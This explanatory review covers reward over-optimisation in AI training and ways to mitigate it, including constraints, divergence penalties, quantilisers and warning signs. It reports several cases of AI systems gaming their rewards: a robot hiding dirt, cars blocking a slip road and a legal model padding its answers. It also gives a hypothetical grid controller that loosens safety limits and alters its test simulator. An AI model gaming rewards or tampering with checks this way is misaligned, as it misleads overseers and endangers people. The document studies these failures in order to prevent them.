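They then trained the model to bring both rewards to these values while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour. In one version the values were minimums, and in another they were exact targets. With exact targets, the multipliers can become negative, so a reward that overshoots its target becomes a penalty.

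Both versions did better than a weighted sum whose weights Moskovitz and colleagues had also tuned over ten runs. Exact targets did slightly better than floors, possibly because floors let the intent reward keep rising past its proxy point. Exact targets were also more stable than the weighted sum when training lasted three times as long as planned. Another version maximised a weighted sum under a ceiling for each reward. It did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

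The results depended on accurate thresholds. With thresholds 10% too low, the goal measure rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With thresholds 10% too high, the rewards went past the point where they were useful, and the goal measure was worse.

Finding the thresholds requires measuring the goal at least occasionally, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. A developer who can do that could instead stop training when the goal measure starts to fall, but with several rewards, one may pass its proxy point while another is still far from it, so no single stopping time suits both. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds within a single run, which took much less computing. However, the range of workable thresholds was small in their task, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

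The method also needs careful tuning. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried it with a learned reward model and found that the multipliers stayed high for too long after the model had met its targets. They responded faster once a simple cut-off replaced the smooth function that had kept them between −1 and 1.

### Limits on harm, length and cheating

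Safe RLHF, another early method, trains one model to predict how helpful an answer is and another to predict how harmful it is. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm within a limit. This is softer than the hard constraint it is listed as in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025), because individual answers can exceed the limit. If the limit is 0.1, one answer in a hundred can have a harm score of 10, as long as the other 99 score 0.

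Several newer methods address this or related problems. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF (2025), which requires high confidence that the model is safe, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and harm while the model writes its answer.

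Developers can turn some objectives into constraints and keep weights on the others. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* describes a mixed score in which the designer chooses fixed weights for soft objectives, while hard ones get multipliers that change during training.

A limit can also replace a weight whose effect is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues had to halve the weight on short answers twice before their model's behaviour clearly changed. *LACONIC* (2026) instead lets the developer set a limit on average answer length, and a multiplier adjusts the penalty to meet it. Because the limit applies to the average, the model can still write more for a hard problem and less for an easy one.

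*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) lets designers state limits as rates, for example that an agent may step on lava in at most 1% of attempts. GRPO favours rewards that vary more, as Ichihara and colleagues also found, and this makes such limits harder to enforce. In a group of 16 answers, a penalty of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half of the answers incur it, but only 0.24 if one does. The same multiplier on the penalty therefore has about half as much influence, relative to the main reward, once violations have become rare. Changing one multiplier also alters the influence of all the other terms.

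Girgis and colleagues rescale each reward and penalty separately before adding them, as Ichihara and colleagues do. This changes the exchange rates, but that matters less here because the method keeps adjusting a multiplier until the limit holds, whatever the starting scale. They report that their method kept to the limits better than the alternatives in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a set of maths problems, with equal or better performance on the main task.

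*IR³* (2026) puts a ceiling on reward hacking. It first splits an estimate of what a trained model is maximising into a clean part and a part due to hacking. It then trains the model further, with a multiplier that rises whenever the hacking part exceeds the ceiling. The paper compares this to a thermostat. The method depends on the accuracy of the estimate, because a hack wrongly counted in the clean part would still earn a reward.

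### Holding everything else still

If an incomplete score causes harm because the optimiser takes resources from the attributes the score omits, a constraint that protects those attributes should prevent the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in their model if the optimiser must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value and the score equals true utility when those attributes are held there. The score then equals true utility in every state the optimiser can reach, so raising one raises the other.

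In the recommender with four attributes, diversity and well-being would stay at 6.5 each. That leaves enough resources to raise revenue and engagement quality from 2 to 2.78 each, which brings the true total from 17 to 18.6. Maximising the same score without the constraint gave a total of 14.1.

The constraint also reduces the harm from mistakes in the weights. If the score counts revenue twice, the total still reaches 18.3, compared with 13.4 without the constraint. However, the constraint prevents worthwhile trade-offs. The best possible total is 20, which requires cutting diversity and well-being to 5. Floors of 5 instead of 6.5 would allow this, but only someone who already knew the best state would know to choose them.

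The hard part is protecting attributes that nobody has listed. The designer left well-being out of the score because it was difficult to measure, and checking that it hasn't changed requires the same measurement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the set of attributes to protect as presumably large and unknown. They say early research tried to avoid this problem by restricting changes to the world as a whole. One such proposal, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, penalises differences between the world as it is and as it would have been without the AI system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version of this general approach to remain difficult.

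A general restriction of this kind has to treat some changes as more important than others. Delivering a parcel changes the positions of a van, a box and many air molecules, none of which matter much, while deleting one file may matter a lot. Weighting the changes by importance would bring back the problem of choosing weights, but for a much longer list of attributes.

### Constraints on the wrong thing

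A limit that affects the result is usually met exactly. In the example with two attributes, the optimiser stops at a diversity of 6 because anything more would reduce revenue. If the measure overstates diversity by 1, the true value will be 5. Raising the floor to 7 would make up for this, but revenue would fall from 8 to 7.1. A fixed margin also helps only if the error doesn't grow as the optimiser searches for outcomes that look more diverse than they are.

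Thresholds are also proxies. An American trial protocol for throat cancer allowed at most either 1% or 1 cm³ of the tissue outside the targets to receive more than 72.6 Gy. *Planning quality and delivery efficiency of sMLC delivered IMRT treatment* describes a plan that exposed 43 cm³ to such doses. This was 0.5% of the tissue, so the plan met the rule, but the paper says it may be clinically unacceptable. For this patient, 1% was about 86 cm³, so the percentage limit was 86 times as lenient as the volume limit.

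Designers can more easily constrain a fault they already know about. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated robot trained with a sensor that counts the squares without visible dirt. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. When trained on the sensor alone, it hid two patches of dirt and put none in the bin. Osei then added a penalty for hiding dirt and for still carrying some at the end. The robot trained with this penalty hid nothing and put two of the four patches in the bin, but it was still carrying a third when time ran out.

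In this small world, the rise in the sensor's count always equals the number of patches in the bin plus the number of penalised acts. A hard cap of K on those acts would therefore guarantee that the number of patches in the bin is at least the rise in the count minus K. The guarantee depends on the list of penalised acts including every trick, which Osei could ensure because she had built the world. The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, when newer data overwrote the demonstrations, the robot's results fell back towards their old level.

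Adding a limit for every known fault can leave no feasible solution. In the recommender, floors of 5 on all four attributes allow exactly one state, and floors of 5.1 allow none. A multiplier method gives no clear warning when the limits can't all be met. The shortfall never disappears, so the multipliers keep rising until the main reward has almost no effect. Checking in advance whether any policy meets the limits can also be difficult. Szepesvári shows that this problem is NP-hard if policies can't choose actions at random, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

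When limits conflict, somebody has to choose which one to relax. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a study of stomach cancer, relaxed the limits for the organs with the largest violations. This allows the software to produce a plan, but the limit furthest from being met may not be the one that matters least to the patient. With language models, a conflict can remain hidden because refusing to answer satisfies almost any limit on harm. Paunova notes that hard constraints can make models refuse too often. Requiring a minimum level of helpfulness would discourage refusals, but for some questions no answer may satisfy both limits.

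## Limiting how hard the score is maximised

A designer who cannot correct a score or find the right constraints for it can still limit how hard the optimiser maximises it. In the three-answer example, average quality rose under light optimisation pressure and fell under heavy pressure, so a limit would have kept most of the gain if the designer had known where to set it.

### Two results from 2022

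In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how far they could optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers got worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to check the results.

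They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They measured the distance from the starting policy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in units called nats. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed these formulas:

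best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's faults reduce it later. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers sampled | Divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.15 |
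| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, half the distance at which the gain returns to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence limit in nats that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

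If the reward models' errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, like the lecturers' luck in the earlier example, the gold reward would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length. Their experiment leaves out another source of error, which is that people comparing answers can make choices that differ from what they want.

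Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the agent's ability instead. They wrote nine faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game, then varied the size of the agent's neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. The true reward fell under five of the nine rewards, and under four of these it dropped abruptly at some level of ability.

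One of the four was the reward for average speed described earlier, which led self-driving cars to block a slip road. Only the larger networks did this, while small ones let the car join the motorway. A developer who tested only small networks would not have seen this strategy.

More ability did not always do harm. In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the goal. Larger networks flew the plane better and passed more checkpoints, so both the reward and the game score rose.

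The two studies seem to disagree about whether a more capable model does more damage. Gao and colleagues tested this on only two sizes of language model, and both could probably already write the long or unusual answers that fooled the reward models. In the traffic task, only the larger networks found the new strategy. Mahmoud and colleagues' later work on checklists resembles Gao's result, since larger models exploited a weak judge about as much as a small one did.

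### What later measurements add

Some newer training methods learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure the goal. The formula predicted these preferences with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent the eventual decline.

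Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a policy may diverge by K nats and the designer has M comparisons, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

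where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With plenty of data, 2 nats allow a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and it takes 8 nats to allow 4. With little data, the second term is the smaller one, and extra divergence cannot raise the limit on the gain.

The designer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M and raises √(log M) by 40%, so 500 times as much data justifies only about twice the divergence.

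Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. The highest gold reward they could reach grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but √(log M) fitted clearly better for the two larger ones. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with human judgements to later research. Their formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not predict how fast the true reward falls if the designer allows too much divergence.

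### Three ways to hold the search back

Best-of-n sampling limits the search to n answers. An answer that scores higher than a share u of ordinary answers becomes nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as in ordinary use, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this multiple over the chosen answers gives the divergence formula above. The multiple never exceeds n, so even a terrible answer with the top score is at most n times as common as in ordinary use.

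Best-of-n is slow at high optimisation pressure because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI reports that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 answers per question to reach the same divergence. At low pressure it can compete with reinforcement learning, and in one project the best of 64 answers beat the model trained with reinforcement learning.

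A second method subtracts a penalty for divergence, weighted by λ, from the score, as in the example with three answers. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The third method is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper introduced by *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI. MIRI gives the example of a system that maximises its stock-market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what people usually do, and ranks the possible actions by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping those actions' relative frequencies in the base distribution.

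The next table applies all three methods to the three answers, of which C has the highest score but the lowest quality.

| Method | Share of answer C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2% | 0.743 |
| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| Best of 16 | 28% | 0.762 |
| Best of 64 | 73% | 0.537 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.03 | 7% | 0.861 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Quantiliser, top half | 4% | 0.880 |
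| Quantiliser, top tenth | 20% | 0.800 |
| Quantiliser, top 2% | 100% | 0.400 |

Every method helps at first but does harm if pushed too far. The quantiliser does best here partly because C is rare and nearly all the other high-scoring answers are good.

### The quantiliser's guarantee

Let P(a) be the probability of action a in ordinary behaviour, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative and which nobody needs to measure. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If Q(a) is its new probability, then Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q, and so

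expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ P(a)h(a)/q = ordinary expected harm ÷ q

For example, suppose a trading program can choose between 10,000 plans that traders use equally often. One would crash the market and cost other people $1 million, and the rest are harmless, so ordinary trading does $100 of expected harm per plan. If the crash plan is also the most profitable, a maximiser picks it and does $1 million of harm. A quantiliser with q = 1% picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so its expected harm is $10,000, which is 100 times the ordinary level and the most the guarantee allows.

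The guarantee holds for any relationship between score and harm, even if someone has designed the score to favour the worst plans. Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q. With n = 10 and q = 10%, both allow at most ten times the ordinary harm, but the quantiliser's choice ranks on average above 95% of ordinary answers, compared with 91% for best-of-n. No other method that caps the increase in any answer's probability at the same factor gets a higher average score than the quantiliser.

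But the guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. If people cause a disaster in one of every million plans, a quantiliser with q = 0.1% may cause one in every thousand plans. Repeated use can also weaken the guarantee. A program that quantilises ten decisions in a row with q = 10% can make some sequences of decisions 10 billion times as likely as they are in ordinary behaviour, so it should rank whole plans instead of single steps.

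A quantiliser also cannot do anything that never occurs in the base distribution. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, q must be one in a million to select only the cures, and the guarantee then allows a million times the ordinary harm. Quantilisers are therefore better suited to tasks that people already do fairly well than to tasks that nobody knows how to do.

### When a divergence penalty fails

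A divergence penalty does not cap how much more likely an answer can become. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of ordinary answers have a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction makes extremely high scores more common but leaves nearly all behaviour unchanged.

Suppose an ordinary answer has an error above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises the share of such answers to 10/t and otherwise leaves the relative frequencies of answers unchanged, so the average score rises by at least 10. The table also gives the divergence for an exponential tail, where the probability of an error above t is e^(−t). The last column gives χ², another measure of distance, for the heavy 1/t³ tail.

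| t | Ordinary share | New share | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, exponential tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100 million |

In the last row, the policy behaves as before in 99,999 cases out of 100,000. The remaining answers have errors so large that they raise the average score by more than 10 points, while average quality hardly changes. The divergence is tiny because it multiplies the small new share of these answers by only the logarithm of how much more likely they have become. With an exponential tail, raising the score by the same amount in this way requires a divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is.

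The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they tested two openly available reward models on random text and on answers from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the best example was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They didn't search every possible text, and newer reward models may behave differently.

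If reward models usually have light tails, heavy-tailed errors probably don't explain the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward model's errors depended on the quality of the answers, so features that inflated the score also made the answers worse.

Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. The checklist scores discussed earlier lie between 0 and 1, so no single answer can raise their average by much, although models exploit them in other ways. For some tasks a cap would distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which must account for very large gains and losses.

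Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise χ², which squares the ratio between new and old probabilities rather than taking its logarithm. In the table, χ² grows as the trick becomes more extreme, so penalising it would discourage the policies that a divergence penalty misses. This works only if the errors have finite variance, because the average score can rise by at most its original standard deviation times √χ².

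They also compare how often policies reach different situations, as well as which actions they choose there. A self-driving car that stops on a slip road may take only a few unusual actions and then spend all its time where ordinary cars seldom wait. To estimate this difference, they train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In all their test environments, penalties based on the situations reached led to higher true reward than penalties based on actions alone. The χ² version was also less sensitive to the penalty's weight than the Kullback–Leibler version, and often led to higher true reward.

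### How much information safe maximisation needs

A designer with enough information about what people want might not need to limit the search. Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case that shows why their minimum, introduced earlier, is D/p bits.

Suppose only 1% of outcomes are safe, and all outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designer must write the score without knowing which. The agent then picks the highest-scoring outcome in that group. For the agent to pick a safe outcome half the time, the score must rank a safe outcome highest in about half of the groups. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, and each group takes about 2.3 bits on average, so the score needs about 2,300 bits. A comparison between two answers gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2,300 comparisons, or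 2.3 million if there were a million groups.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best result of a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with random controls, for example, falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is the result of skilfully maximising an arbitrary score. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of something nobody wants.

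One example is a program that runs an energy grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that it still passes the tests. A less capable program could not do this, and a program that acted at random would be unlikely to cause a large blackout.

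This is also why limited ability can make a poor score useful. Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, uses a divergence penalty to keep the agent close to a mixture of the best uninformed policies. When the pressure is very low, the change in true reward is proportional to the covariance between the score and the true reward across that mixture. Any positive correlation is then enough for a small improvement, which is why light pressure helped in the example with three answers. But the theorem proves only that a suitable score and level of pressure exist, and gives no method for finding either.

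The case for catastrophe depends on several assumptions, besides the one that people's judgement of one outcome reveals little about other outcomes:

- The designer fixes the score before the agent learns about its environment. Developers can in fact correct a score after seeing a failure, and Marklund and colleagues agree that they can usually rule out any particular failure this way. They recommend that agents keep learning what people want, for example by asking about outcomes they are unsure of.
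- The agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises the score completely. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer learns. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model would behave like a maximiser.
- The score depends only on outcomes. A system trained to imitate people's actions is outside the theorem, though it may also be unable to do things people can't.
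- What people want is unrelated to what the agent can achieve. This seems doubtful where people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, since many easily reachable outcomes are then ones they like.

The bound counts information from every source, not only the comparisons that developers collect. A reward model built from a language model may also have learned a lot about people's wishes from ordinary text. The theorem does not establish how much of this knowledge affects the model's scores for unfamiliar outcomes, which is an empirical question.

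Aouad and colleagues use a similar model of choosing between outcomes but reach a less alarming conclusion. In their model, an answer the designer knows nothing about is on average as good as an ordinary one, so choosing it by mistake does no harm. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that an arbitrary outcome picked by a powerful optimiser is usually much worse than ordinary behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for an agent that can reshape a power grid, but less so for a model choosing between 16 drafts of an email.

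### Signs that optimisation has gone too far

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when optimising a score further will start to work against the intended goal, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues did predict how the gold reward would change, but only because they could measure it at any time. Karwowski and colleagues' rule for stopping early requires a known upper bound on the angle between proxy and goal. A developer who has neither the measurements nor the bound has to look for warning signs during training.

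In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested several such signs on an 8-billion-parameter model that answered yes-or-no legal questions. They trained it on a weighted sum of three features: the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the answer (0.3). They put the features on a common scale and capped each one. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

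| 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it did so | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model mostly stopped giving an answer. It was instructed to put its yes or no at the end, but it could write only 256 tokens, and the reward kept rising for answers longer than that. It wrote legal prose and often reached the limit before answering. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer, though a test with a higher limit would help settle this. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model could still reason about law.

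One of their warning signs was the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training answers. They expected it to be near 1 for a sound reward and to drift towards 0 or below for one that the model was exploiting. Instead, it stayed near 0 throughout training and ended at −0.02, because the proxy had little to do with correctness from the start. A developer watching only for a fall would have missed the problem, but could have rejected the reward before training by checking the starting value.

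A high correlation is not a reliable sign of safety either. Pan and colleagues found that the correlation was usually lower in trained agents than in early ones but often remained strongly positive, even where the true reward had dropped. For instance, even if a policy leaves some cars stranded, light traffic on a given run could raise both average speed and the reward for short journeys. Conversely, Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that with normally distributed errors, the correlation among selected options can fall towards zero while the goal keeps improving.

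Sahoo and Shenk's other measure, the "regret gap", is the rise in proxy reward minus the rise in true reward, which is rescaled to match the proxy during the first tenth of training. The gap had grown to 1.1 by the end, which means the model had gained about 1.1 points of proxy reward with no matching gain in correctness. An early warning was the drop in accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps.

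The correlation, the regret gap and the accuracy all require the correct answers, and so a measure of the goal. Two checks that did not use such a measure failed. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score for how lawyerly an answer looked, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also favoured. The score rose close to its maximum and could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. A check on the form of citations accepted all 12 case names it found in a sample of the trained model's answers, including one, "Boxx v. Long", that appeared five times. Nobody had yet looked the names up in a database of real cases.

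Pan and colleagues tried to detect problematic policies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy that people had judged acceptable. They measured how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, where chance would give 50%. The detector that did best on one traffic task scored 89% there but only 45% on the epidemic task. Another scored 88% on the epidemic task but 57% on a different traffic task. Such detectors also respond to any unfamiliar behaviour, including improvements.

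Even occasional measurements of the goal can help a developer predict where it will peak. Suppose best-of-n sampling raises people's ratings by 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2. Gao and colleagues' formula then gives α = 1 and β = 0.2, so the developer can expect the peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per question, before reaching it. This works only while the formula holds. Two measurements from small driving networks would not have helped a developer predict that the larger network would stop its car on the slip road.
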